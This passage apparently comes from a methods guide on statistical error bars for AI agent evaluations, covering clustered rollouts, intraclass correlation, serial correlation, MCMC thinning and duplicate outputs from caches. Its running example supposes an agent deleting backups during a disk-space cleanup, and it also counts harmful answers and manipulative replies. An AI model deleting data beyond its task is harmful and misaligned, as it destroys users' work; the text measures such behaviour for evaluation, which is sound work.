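Some procedures also redraw the outcomes within each chosen cluster. This counts part of the within-cluster noise twice, since the clusters' observed shares already contain it. The excess is small when the ICC is high. Redrawing outcomes in the disk-space example would widen the interval by about 13%, so it is better to keep the clusters intact.

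For planning the next evaluation she also needs the ICC itself. The 20 observed shares have a variance of 0.0432. Part of that is noise from having only ten continuations per prefix, and it has to come off:

$$\hat\sigma_w^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{m}{m-1}\hat V_i(1-\hat V_i) = 0.132, \qquad \hat\sigma_b^2 = 0.0432 - \frac{0.132}{10} = 0.030$$

The estimated ICC is then 0.030/(0.030 + 0.132) = 0.185. Without the subtraction it would be 0.25.

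That omission affects published figures. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, estimate the variance between questions from the raw variance of question averages. On one set of questions, their ICC fell from 0.428 with two trials per question to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. They attribute the fall to better estimates of question difficulty from more trials. If the true value is about 0.30, the missing subtraction alone would produce estimates of roughly 0.48, 0.35 and 0.30, enough to explain the decline.

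### Few prefixes, or only one

The clustered standard error estimates the spread between prefixes from the prefixes in the sample. With only one prefix, there is no spread to observe. That prefix's average is the overall average, so its deviations sum to zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero. A bootstrap that resamples prefixes also gives zero, because it draws the same prefix every time.

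With only a handful of prefixes, the formula usually gives too small a value. An evaluator who draws four prefixes from the disk-space task has about a 32% chance of getting none in which the agent called the backups redundant. Her four shares will then lie close together around 0.1, so the interval will be narrow and miss the true value.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how often a nominal 95% interval from the cluster bootstrap contains the score on the whole pool of problems. A model answered maths problems built from templates, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and computed the interval for each. The intervals contained the whole-pool score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. For sets of 40 coding tasks, clustered by code repository, the figure was 82% with four repositories, 53% with two and zero with one.

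Part of the remedy is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for error in the estimated spread. The multiplier is 2.09 for 20 prefixes, 2.78 for five and 12.7 for two. For the counts above, the interval becomes 0.20 ± 0.097, compared with 0.20 ± 0.055 for the naive interval.

The t multiplier assumes roughly normal averages, which is doubtful when there are few clusters and most shares are near zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this kind of problem in simulations. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent outcomes are approximately normal. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the CLT contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With small clustered datasets, intervals from both ordinary and clustered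 standard errors were too short. Bootstrap intervals were also too short with independent data.

The only method that kept its promised coverage across their clustered datasets was a Bayesian one. It gives each cluster its own success rate θ_c, which varies around the overall rate θ according to a beta distribution:

$$\theta_c \sim \mathrm{Beta}\bigl(d\,\theta,\; d\,(1-\theta)\bigr)$$

A small d means clusters differ a lot; the ICC in this model is 1/(1 + d). The method starts from broad assumptions about θ and d, weights each combination of values by how well it explains the counts, and calculates the interval from the weighted values. The simulated data came from the same model, which favours the method. Bowyer and colleagues also tried cases where the starting assumptions were wrong, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. But with a single prefix,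 the data contain almost no information about d, so the width of the interval depends largely on what the analyst assumed.

Data from earlier evaluations can supply the missing information. Qiu estimated the ICC on separate data and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the maths problems and to 94% or 95% on the coding tasks, including the sets from a single repository. The adjustment worked less well when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage with ten templates was only 76%.

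The same step would have corrected the error bars of the evaluator who took 200 continuations from one prefix. If she had an ICC of 0.1875 from an earlier study, the design effect would be 38 and she would multiply her standard error by 6.2. An estimate of 0.1 would then have an interval from 0 to 0.36, and an estimate of 0.5 would have one from 0.07 to 0.93. Both intervals contain the true rate of 0.2, and they are appropriately wide because one prefix provides little information about the task.

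An ICC from a small earlier study can be far off. Qiu used six source questions to predict how much the scores would scatter on sets from ten templates, and in nine out of ten splits of the data the error was between −38% and +20%. With 15 questions, the range was −11% to +16%.

### Tasks, prefixes and continuations

If the evaluator wants the average rate over a population of tasks, there is another level. With K random tasks, n prefixes per task and m continuations per prefix, the variance is

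$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{Kn} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Knm}$$

where σ_task² is the variance of p across tasks, and the other two are averages over tasks of the variances defined above. Suppose that they are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.13, and that she has 10 tasks with 5 prefixes each and 4 continuations per prefix. Her 200 outcomes give a standard error of 0.072. If she clustered by prefix and ignored the tasks, she would expect about 0.045, and the naive formula would give 0.032.

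She can get a correct error bar by treating each task as a cluster, in the clustered standard error or in the bootstrap, without estimating each level separately. This works because the spread of the ten task averages already includes the noise from prefixes and continuations. She then has 10 clusters, so the warnings about small numbers apply to the tasks, however many continuations she has.

If she cares only about these ten tasks, the first term disappears, and she can compute the variance within each task and combine the results. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) follows this approach in a test where one agent writes a software library and other agents solve problems with it. It repeats the library-writing phase three times per task, reduces each library's results to one score, and measures how the three scores vary around that task's average. It uses a t multiplier because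 each task has only three scores.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling several tasks when estimating an ICC makes differences between tasks look like differences between the groups within them. In the example, the ICC among prefixes of the same task is 0.03/0.16 = 0.19. An analyst who pooled all 50 prefixes would get about 0.07/0.20 = 0.35 and would then choose too few continuations per prefix for a study of one task.

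Sampling can also have levels below the prefix. An evaluator may sample several next actions from a prefix and then several continuations from each action. *Critical-State RL* (2026) points out that extra continuations cannot make up for sampling too few actions, for the same reason that they cannot make up for sampling too few prefixes.

### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how much repeated runs are worth. The study gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each, for 15,840 runs in all. LeetCode's judge decided whether each program was correct. The clusters are problems, and every run starts from scratch. The formulas also apply to prefixes, with a problem's success probability playing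 the role of V, but the numerical results do not carry over.

For the more detailed instructions, the median ICC was 0.744, and values ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. These figures exclude two of the 16 models because their settings were inconsistent or outside the researchers' control. Such high values mean that a model tended to solve a problem every time or never. Averaged over the models, 80% of problems had five successes or none.

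Zhou and colleagues then examined the interval from pooling all 495 runs of a model as if they were independent. This interval was too narrow by a median factor of 2.05 for predicting performance on new problems of the same kind, and too wide by a median factor of 1.96 for describing performance on these 99 problems. GPT-4.1, for example, succeeded in 59.6% of its runs, and its pooled interval was 8.6 percentage points wide. The correct width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for the fixed set.

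Both errors follow from the intraclass correlation (ICC), ρ = 0.744. For inference to new problems, the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99 because pooling leaves out the design effect. For inference about the fixed set, the pooled interval is too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.744) = 1.98 because the only noise is the within-problem variance, which is a share 1 − ρ of the total variance.

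The same two targets exist for prefixes. If the evaluator in the disk-space example wanted only the average value of her 20 prefixes, the right standard error would be √(0.13/200) = 0.025. The naive 0.028 is only slightly too large because the ICC is low.

How much could more runs per problem help? Zhou and colleagues define a variance ceiling, the largest factor by which unlimited repetition can reduce the variance of a single-run score:

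$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m=1)}{\mathrm{Var}(m=\infty)} = 1 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1}{\rho}$$

The median ceiling was 1.34, and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. Endless repetition would shorten the interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained most. The ceiling for the disk-space prefixes is 5.3, so repetition helps much more there.

The uncertainty about new problems also makes the ranking of the models less reliable. For a fair comparison, each round of the bootstrap used the same resampled problems for every model. Of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking, 12 could not be distinguished at the 95% level. The top three models, which scored 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%, were among these pairs.

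They derive the same square-root rule for the best number of repeats, with the cost of obtaining a new verified problem replacing the prefix cost. On this benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. They still advise two or three runs per problem in a pilot study, because one run per problem is not enough to estimate how much of the variance is noise.

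In simulations with similar variances, intervals from their two-level bootstrap contained the population rate about 95% of the time, while the pooled intervals contained it only 60% to 72% of the time. The ICCs are specific to the setting. The researchers set the temperature to a low 0.3 where they could, which makes a model's choices less random and so reduces the variation within a problem. Each run was also a single reply containing a program, with no tools or intermediate steps.

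### ICCs measured for agents

Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use with three levels of difficulty.

| GAIA level | GPT-4o success rate | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 success rate | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

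Eight systems had ICCs between 0.50 and 0.74 on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents. These values aren't corrected for noise, but with 64 trials per question, the correction would hardly change them.

Even the paper's general recipe for a standard error uses the naive formula, dividing by the total number of runs. For GPT-4o on Level 1, that would give an interval of ±1.4 percentage points from 53 questions. The interval in the paper's results is ±8.7 points, which matches the variation between questions.

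The ICC varied with the model and question difficulty. GPT-5 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o at every level of GAIA, but a lower one on FRAMES, where GPT-5's was 0.50 and GPT-4o's was 0.74. Qiu found a similar spread among 129 systems on the same coding tasks, with the share of variance between repositories ranging from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of systems.

These clusters are all questions, templates or repositories. An evaluator who branches runs of one task needs the ICC among prefixes at her own branch point, which may be far lower or higher than the ICCs for these clusters. She can estimate it in a pilot by taking at least two continuations from each prefix. With only one, she cannot separate differences between prefixes from noise within them.

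## Serial correlation along a run and between sampling steps

Any two continuations of one prefix are equally correlated, but in a sequence of observations, neighbours are usually more strongly correlated than distant observations. An evaluator gets such sequences when she scores every step of a transcript, branches from several points along it, or uses a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampler, which makes each new sample by changing the last one.

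### Scoring every step

Suppose an evaluator scores 900 steps of one long run for false statements. An agent that misreads a file at step 40 may repeat the error at steps 41 and 42, so the scores are correlated. The autocorrelation at lag k, ρ_k, is the correlation between scores k steps apart.

The variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair. In a long sequence nearly every score has two partners at distance k, one on each side, so the variance of the average is about

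$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1}\rho_k\Bigr), \qquad \mathrm{ESS} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1}\rho_k}$$

where σ² is the variance of one score. Often the correlation shrinks by a constant factor r with each step, so that ρ_k = r^k. The sum is then r/(1 − r), and the denominator becomes (1 + r)/(1 − r). With r = 0.8 the sum is 4 and the denominator is 9, so 900 steps are worth 100 independent ones.

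The size of r depends on the score. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured 66 scores in 202 conversations between people and chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of turns in all. For the change in meaning from one turn to the next, the average lag-one autocorrelation was 0.057, which gives an ESS of 10,394. Running totals, which carry every earlier turn forward, had an autocorrelation of 0.928 and an ESS of only 435.

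Schessl then looked for scores associated with manipulative replies and similar labels. Of 81 associations that looked significant when every turn counted as independent, 34 were no longer significant after correction. In 50 conversations that Schessl had set aside, 57% of the associations that had stayed significant appeared again, compared with 30% of those that had lost significance.

Some of the 34 may still be real. The denominator for a correlation between two sequences depends on the product of their autocorrelations, but Schessl's formula uses only the score's autocorrelation. If r is 0.8 for the score and 0.5 for the label, the denominator is 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3, instead of 9. However, the conversations came from only five users, and the correction ignores any similarity between conversations of the same user.

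Correlated steps also make it unsafe to calculate a run's reliability from the reliability of its steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) tested agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from the goal. For one model, multiplying the shares of correct steps predicted that 49% of runs would get through 20 steps without an error, but 62% did, because errors were concentrated in certain runs. The paper's measure of how strongly a step depends on earlier steps was only 0.035 under this lenient definition, but 0.395 when a correct step had to make progress.

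### Estimating the error from one sequence

The autocorrelations are unknown in practice, and three common methods allow for them.

Batch means is the simplest method. The evaluator cuts the sequence into b long batches, averages each one and treats the b averages as independent. If their standard deviation is s_b, the standard error is s_b/√b, with a t multiplier for b − 1 degrees of freedom. Each batch must be much longer than the span over which steps are correlated. With r = 0.8 and ten batches of 90 steps, neighbouring averages have a correlation of only 0.03, and the standard error is about 2% too small. With 90 batches of ten steps, the correlation is 0.29 and the standard error is 22% too small. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, passes on the advice to use no more than 10 to 30 batches.

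The block bootstrap resamples blocks of consecutive steps and joins them until the new sequence is as long as the original. This preserves correlations within each block but loses those across the joins, so the blocks must be long.

Newey-West errors, which are standard in economics, use the estimated covariances directly. If γ̂_k is the estimated covariance between scores k steps apart, then

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl[\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Bigl(1 - \frac{k}{L+1}\Bigr)\hat\gamma_k\Bigr]$$

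The weights fall steadily to zero just beyond a chosen lag L. Geyer explains that some such limit is necessary because the estimates at long lags are mostly noise, which would overwhelm the result if they were all added up. But the weights also remove some real correlation. With r = 0.8, the standard error is about 21% too small on average when L = 10 and about 7% too small when L = 30.

These methods need a lot of data even under ideal conditions. Geyer simulated a 10,000-step sequence with r = 0.98 and an ESS of about 100. Nominal 95% intervals from six methods, including three versions of batch means, contained the true average only 87.5% to 91% of the time.

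### Why whole runs are safer

All three methods assume that the sequence is stationary, meaning that its average, variance and autocorrelations stay the same throughout. Agent runs are seldom stationary. For example, a coding agent that reads files, then edits them, then runs tests may make few errors while reading and many while editing.

Differences in the error rate between phases or between runs can bias the error bar in either direction. Suppose every run has 30 reading steps with an error rate of 0.05 and 30 editing steps with a rate of 0.25. The expected rate per run is 0.15, but batch means would treat the difference between the phases as random variation and make the interval too wide. Suppose instead that an early misunderstanding raises the error rate for the whole of some runs. Methods like batch means measure variation around the run's own average, so they cannot detect a shift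 that lasts the entire run, and the interval is too narrow for predicting other runs.

What happens in a run often determines when it ends. In ALFWorld, a successful agent stops early, while a failing one continues until it has used its 50 steps. One model that Lin and colleagues tested averaged 16.3 steps with a 97% success rate on the easiest type of task, and 46.1 steps with a 13.5% success rate on the hardest. Late steps therefore come mostly from failing runs. Another model succeeded in 31.7% of its episodes, but those episodes contained only 11.0% of its steps.

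It is safer to treat each independent run as one cluster, using either the clustered standard error or a bootstrap that redraws whole runs. Both methods allow for any pattern of correlation within a run, including distinct phases, and for runs of different lengths. Lin and colleagues redraw whole games in ALFWorld because several runs of the same game share its difficulty. The evaluator still has to decide whether to average over steps, which gives long runs more weight, or over runs.

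If her 900 steps came from 15 runs, she has 15 clusters. If they all came from one run, she can describe that run but has no sound error bar for the next one. She loses little by skipping the corrections within short runs, since 30 steps with r = 0.8 carry about as much information as three independent ones.

### Several branch points on one run

An evaluator might branch from each run twice, say at steps 10 and 17, in the hope of getting more information from it. The two prefix values are correlated, and theory gives their exact covariance.

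A prefix's value is the average over its possible extensions, so the values along a run form a martingale, meaning that whatever has happened so far, the expected next value is the current value. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a paper on training robots, proves this for an agent's chance of success under its own policy. It also proves that, after a prefix with value V, the squared changes in value over the rest of the run add up, on average, to V(1 − V). This expected sum is 0.25 when V = 0.5 but only 0.09 when V = 0.1.

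Take a step s and a later step t. The value at t is the value at s plus a change, V_t = V_s + (V_t − V_s). The change averages zero whatever the prefix at s was, so it is uncorrelated with V_s, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(V_s, V_t) = \mathrm{Var}(V_s)$$

In the disk-space example Var(V) is 0.03 at step 10. Suppose it has grown to 0.08 by step 17. The average of the two values then has variance

$$\frac{0.03 + 0.08 + 2 \times 0.03}{4} = 0.0425$$

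That is worse than the 0.03 from step 10 alone. V_17 is V_10 plus whatever happened in the next seven steps of this one run, so it adds noise and no information about p. An evaluator who assumed the two values were independent would have calculated 0.0275 and wrongly concluded that the second branch point helped.

These figures assume that she knows each value exactly. With a limited number of continuations, the later point can help a little, because its outcomes average out some of the noise in the earlier ones. The average variance of a single continuation falls from 0.13 at step 10 to 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08 at step 17. The table gives the resulting variance for one run, and the variance for n independent runs is that figure divided by n.

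| Continuations from one run | Variance |
|---|---|
| 10 from step 10 | 0.0430 |
| 10 from each step, weighted equally | 0.0478 |
| 10 from each step, with 18% of the weight on step 17 | 0.0406 |
| 20 from step 10 | 0.0365 |

Even with the best weights, ten continuations from each of steps 10 and 17 are less useful than 20 from step 10. Continuations from step 17 are shorter and therefore cheaper, but if they cost half as much, the money for ten from each step would buy 15 from step 10, with a variance of 0.0387.

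Later branch points help show where in a run the risk changes. The difference V_t − V_s has variance Var(V_t) − Var(V_s), which is 0.05 here. All continuations from all branch points of a run belong in one cluster when computing an error bar on p.

The martingale property requires valid continuations, including the correct remaining budget, but the branch point does not have to be at a fixed step. The evaluator can branch when the agent first mentions the backups, because this rule depends only on what has already happened. The average must then include the final outcomes of runs that never mention them. The property fails if the choice of branch point depends on how the run ends.

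### Runs chosen for how they ended

Evaluators often branch from a run because it failed, or because it contained an incident. A prefix with value V leads to a run without the behaviour with probability 1 − V, so choosing such runs favours prefixes with low values. Choosing runs that showed the behaviour favours high ones. The average values become

$$E[V_t \mid \text{no behaviour}] = p - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_t)}{1-p}, \qquad E[V_t \mid \text{behaviour}] = p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_t)}{p}$$

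For the disk-space task, with p = 0.2, this gives:

| Branch point | All runs | Runs without a deletion | Runs with a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Step 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Step 17 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| End | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |

Fresh continuations still estimate the value of each prefix correctly, but their average over the chosen runs no longer estimates p, and the covariance rule above no longer holds. V also drifts towards the known ending, so a decline along a failed run is not evidence that the run was unusual. For example, the SWE-bench value curves of Shen and colleagues must all fall from the task's success rate to zero.

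### Chains of samples

Some distributions are easy to define but hard to sample from, such as a model's replies restricted to those that follow a given grammar. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses an MCMC method that starts with one valid reply, keeps a random prefix, generates a new ending, and either accepts the new version or keeps the old one. The Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule ensures that in the long run each reply appears as often as the target distribution requires. Some methods for estimating rare events, such as the one in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), also use MCMC moves to make duplicated samples differ again.

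Successive replies in such a chain share a prefix, and after a rejection they are identical. Early replies also depend on the chain's starting point, so the evaluator discards them as burn-in.

Geyer considers discarding the first 1% or 2% of a chain usually enough, provided the chain is long. But a chain of texts can take very long to settle. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) warns that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially after a poor start, and that long texts worsen the problem. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) studied an easier case, in which a small language model repeatedly redraws single words of a passage. At high temperature, where the model's choices are most random, the time to lose all resemblance to the original passage grew in proportion to n log n for a passage of n tokens. Going from 100 to 200 tokens would multiply that time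 by about 2.3.

After the burn-in, the formula for steps applies again. Its denominator, 1 + 2Σρ_k, is the autocorrelation time, the number of chain steps equivalent to one independent sample. *Training-Free Generation of Protein Sequences from Small Family Alignments via Stochastic Attention* (2026) ran chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 2,000, although the chains had settled after about 300 to 600. The autocorrelation time of the energy, a score that the sampler itself uses, was between 76 and 122 steps, so the remaining 3,000 steps of a chain were equivalent to only about 35 independent samples. Other properties of a chain's samples, such as whether a sampled reply is harmful, can have different autocorrelation times.

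To estimate the autocorrelation time from data, Geyer adds the estimated autocorrelations in adjacent pairs and stops at the first pair with a negative sum. For chains of this kind the true sums are always positive, so a negative sum indicates that the estimates are now mostly noise. The results still tend to be optimistic, and *Implementing MCMC* (2024) warns that correlation is usually positive, which biases the estimated variance downward.

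A chain can appear to have converged when it hasn't. An example in Geyer's own paper originally contained a mistake that left the chain with no stationary distribution, and a run of a million steps did not reveal it. Geyer therefore prefers one very long chain to many short ones, which may agree only because they have all missed the same region. Link and Eaton (2012), in *On thinning of chains in MCMC*, recommend running several independent chains and using the spread of their averages to measure precision. An evaluator who can run several long chains can follow both recommendations by treating each chain as an independent run, although agreement among the chains still can't prove that they have reached every region.

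### Thinning

Many users keep only every k-th sample of a chain so that the rest are nearly independent. Link and Eaton found that about 40% of the ecology papers that described their sampling did this. Discarding samples makes the naive standard error more accurate but the estimate less precise. For example, 900 samples with r = 0.8 are equivalent to 100 independent ones. If the evaluator keeps every tenth, the correlation between neighbours falls to 0.11, but the 90 remaining samples are equivalent to about 73 independent ones.

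Geyer proved that for any reversible chain, a class that includes basic Metropolis-Hastings, thinning makes the average less precise if using a sample takes no computation. In one of Link and Eaton's studies, which compared two growth models for crocodiles, the chain had five million steps and a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.981. Keeping only every hundredth step would have raised the variance of the average by 28%.

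The result changes if each sample is expensive to process. Owen (2015), in *Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler*, lets one chain step cost 1 unit and the processing of one sample cost g units. Thinning saves processing, and the savings pay for a longer chain. For the same total budget, keeping every k-th sample multiplies the ESS by

$$\frac{1+g}{k+g} \times \frac{1+r}{1-r} \times \frac{1-r^k}{1+r^k}$$

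when the autocorrelations decay geometrically. With positive r, some thinning helps whenever g is greater than (1 − r)²/(2r). For r = 0.8 this threshold is only 0.025, but the gain can never exceed a factor of 1 + g, so thinning is hardly worth the trouble when processing is cheap. Owen's tables give the best spacing and the gain in ESS:

| Cost of processing, g | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
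| 1 | every 2nd, 1.20 times | every 8th, 1.68 times | every 39th, 1.93 times |
| 10 | every 4th, 2.08 times | every 17th, 5.53 times | every 83rd, 9.29 times |
| 100 | every 7th, 2.79 times | every 32nd, 13.57 times | every 172nd, 51.61 times |

Suppose that a chain step costs 1 cent, careful grading costs 10 cents per reply, and r = 0.9. With $110, the evaluator could grade 1,000 consecutive replies, equivalent to about 53 independent replies. If she instead grades every 17th reply, she can afford 407 grades from a chain of about 6,900 steps, equivalent to about 291 independent replies.

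The exact spacing between graded replies matters little. Owen repeats a rule of thumb that when correlations decay slowly and processing is resource-intensive, about half the budget should go to running the chain and half to processing. In this example, that means grading every tenth reply, which still multiplies the ESS by about 5.0.

The same reasoning applies to grading the steps of finished transcripts. An evaluator with many transcripts and an expensive grader should grade a few widely spaced steps in each transcript before grading every step in any one.

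## Duplicate outputs and overlapping subsets

Suppose an evaluator sends a model the same dangerous request ten times. Six replies are the same refusal, word for word, and the other four are distinct harmful answers. If the replies are independent draws, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.4. If a data-cleaning script first deletes repeated texts, one refusal and four harmful answers remain, and the estimate becomes 0.8.

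The correct estimate is 0.4, because each refusal was a separate occasion on which the model could have complied. The error from deduplication grows with the number of draws. At the same rates, 100 draws would contain about 60 identical refusals and 40 distinct harmful answers, and removing repeats would give 40/41, or 0.98.

Now suppose the model wrote the refusal only once and a cache returned it five more times. Then there are five draws, four of them harmful, and 0.8 is the better estimate. Both cases yield the same ten texts, so the evaluator has to know how each one was produced.

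### How often independent draws repeat

Independent draws can easily be identical when replies are short. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Most models answered each question 30 times at temperature 1. For the median combination of model and question, the most common answer made up 71% of the replies. In 2,040 of about 6,600 combinations, every reply was the same. For example, Qwen3-Max chose 42 all 30 times when asked for a random number in English.

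Long texts rarely repeat by chance. If two independent samples agreed on each successive token with probability 0.99, they would agree on all of 1,000 tokens only about 4 times in 100,000. Two identical long transcripts are therefore probably copies, unless the temperature is so low that the model's outputs hardly vary.

### Caches and repeated seeds

A prompt cache (or prefix cache) stores the model's internal calculations for text it has already read. The model still draws a new reply, so the draws remain independent. At least 13.4% of Bruckner's requests used a prompt cache, which did no harm. A response cache instead stores the reply itself and returns it when the same request arrives again.

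*Response Caching* describes an optional cache of the second kind from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers. The cache returns the stored text at any temperature, for five minutes by default. If a second identical request arrives before the first reply is stored, both requests get fresh replies. The number of copies can therefore depend on whether the evaluator sends requests all at once or one after another.

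Some software caches outputs by default. DSPy's *Language Models* explains that the library, which is used to build programs around language models, returns the same output for a repeated call unless the user turns caching off. In an agent evaluation, one cached reply can lead to a duplicate of the whole run. If the first reply is the same and the tools respond in the same way, the second request is also the same, and so on to the end. If a tool output differs, perhaps because it contains the time, the later requests no longer match. The evaluator has then unintentionally created two branches that share a prefix.

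Evaluation tools differ in how they prevent a cache from returning the same reply for repeated samples. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, Inspect includes the repetition number in the key it uses to look up stored replies, so ten repetitions get ten separate draws. Users can turn this off. Even when it is on, rerunning the same evaluation with caching within a week would return the same ten replies, and pooling the two batches would count every draw twice. The toolkit lmms-eval is stricter and never caches requests with a temperature above zero, according to its *Response Cache* documentation. In DSPy, the user can force a fresh draw by giving each call its own rollout number and a temperature above zero.

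*Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a cache that stores a sequence of separate draws for every prompt. The programmer marks each use of a model as repeatable or independent. A repeatable call starts again from the beginning of the sequence, while an independent call takes the next unused draw, and the cache requests more from the model when the stored draws run out. In a test on a program that repairs ambiguous coding tasks, doubling the sampled solutions per task from 20 to 40 cost $0.84 with the cache and $1.68 without it, because the first 20 were already stored. The 40 solutions are independent of one another, but they include the original 20, so the results from 20 and from 40 cannot be used as independent confirmation of each other.

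Repeated random seeds also produce copies. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the current version of this program for running models sets its seed to 0 by default, so results stay consistent between launches even at temperatures above zero. An evaluator who launches the program ten times and takes one rollout each time may get the same rollout ten times. However, vLLM does not guarantee exact reproduction. Small numerical differences can make two runs with the same seed diverge partway, and a search for identical texts would then miss the shared seed.

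### Weights and Kish's effective sample size

Once the evaluator knows which records are copies, she can merge the copies of each draw into one weighted record. For copies created by caches or seeds, the weight should normally be 1, since the number of copies is unrelated to how likely the reply was. Other methods copy a text deliberately to make it count more. If a sampler copies a text five times for this reason, the merged record must keep a weight of 5, or the estimate will be biased.

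Unequal weights reduce precision. If independent outcomes with variance σ² have weights wᵢ, their weighted average has variance σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². Comparing this with σ²/n gives the effective sample size named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If eight records contain one output that appears five times and three that appear once each, the weights are 5, 1, 1 and 1, so the ESS is 8²/(25 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 64/28, or about 2.3. The formula for clusters of unequal size gives the same result when the ICC is 1, because copies agree perfectly. If the five copies came from a cache, giving all four draws equal weight raises the ESS to 4.

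To find duplicates to merge, the evaluator should log the seed, time and request identifier for every reply. An identifier alone may not reveal a copy, since OpenRouter gives each cached reply a new one. However, OpenRouter also marks cached replies with a header and reports their token counts as zero. In an example from DSPy's cache tutorial, a fresh call took 4.38 seconds, while a cached one took 0.0005 seconds and had an empty usage record.

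She should also publish the unmerged records and the rule she used to merge them. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes a format for this, including a list of everything an analysis dropped or collapsed. It also examines 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, and finds that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score.

### Testing for a hidden cache

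A provider might cache replies without announcing it. The evaluator can test for this by comparing how often replies match within one request and across separate requests. Many interfaces can return several replies to a single request, which the model draws separately. Let q be the share of matching pairs among them. She then sends the identical request again and again, waiting for each response, and compares replies in the same position. If a share κ of these pairs are copies, the expected match rate across requests is

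$$a = \kappa + (1-\kappa)\,q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa = \frac{a-q}{1-q}$$

If 30 of 100 pairs match within requests (q = 0.30) and 65 of 100 match across them, then κ is 0.35/0.7, or 0.5, so about half of the repeated requests returned copies. If each reply belongs to only one pair, the difference of 0.35 is more than five times its standard error of 0.066, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test works best with a question that has many possible answers, because copies are hard to detect when q is close to 1.

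If the interface returns only one reply at a time, she can estimate q by sending requests that the cache will treat as different. For OpenRouter's own cache, changing the order of the fields in the request is enough, and this leaves the prompt unchanged.

Bruckner used response times instead. Of the 2,040 combinations in which every reply was the same, only 14 had a median response time below half the model's normal time, and none was close to instant. This is good evidence against a cache that answered every repeat. It is weaker evidence against one that answered only some of them, because a few fresh draws could have added a second answer, which would have excluded the combination from the 2,040.

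Hidden copies would also inflate an ICC. If a fraction κ of run pairs are copies, an ICC of ρ would appear as κ + (1 − κ)ρ, because two copied runs always have the same outcome. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that caching by a provider would violate their assumption of independent runs, and that they did not monitor for it. If one pair in ten had been a copy, their median ICC of 0.744 would correspond to a true value of 0.716, a small difference.

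### Grading identical outputs once

If six rollouts produce the same refusal, an evaluator may count all six but grade the text only once. This is valid if the grade depends only on the text. An agent's grade often also depends on what the agent did. For example, two runs can end with the same message, "Cleanup complete", when only one has deleted the backups. Even identical programs can receive different grades. Zhou and colleagues note that LeetCode's verdicts on time and memory limits can change between submissions of the same code.

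Using a single grade for all the duplicates also applies any grading error to all of them. Suppose a grader calls a refusal harmful with probability 0.1, independently each time. The six refusals then add 0.06 to the estimated rate on average, whether they are graded once or six times. But the standard deviation of this error is 0.07 with six separate grades and 0.18 with one, because a single mistake then changes the rate by 0.6.

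Grading identical outputs separately helps less if the grader misreads the text every time, since all six grades would be wrong. It makes more sense to grade each distinct text once and have a person check the most frequent ones, because a mistake there affects the most outputs.

### Sampling without replacement

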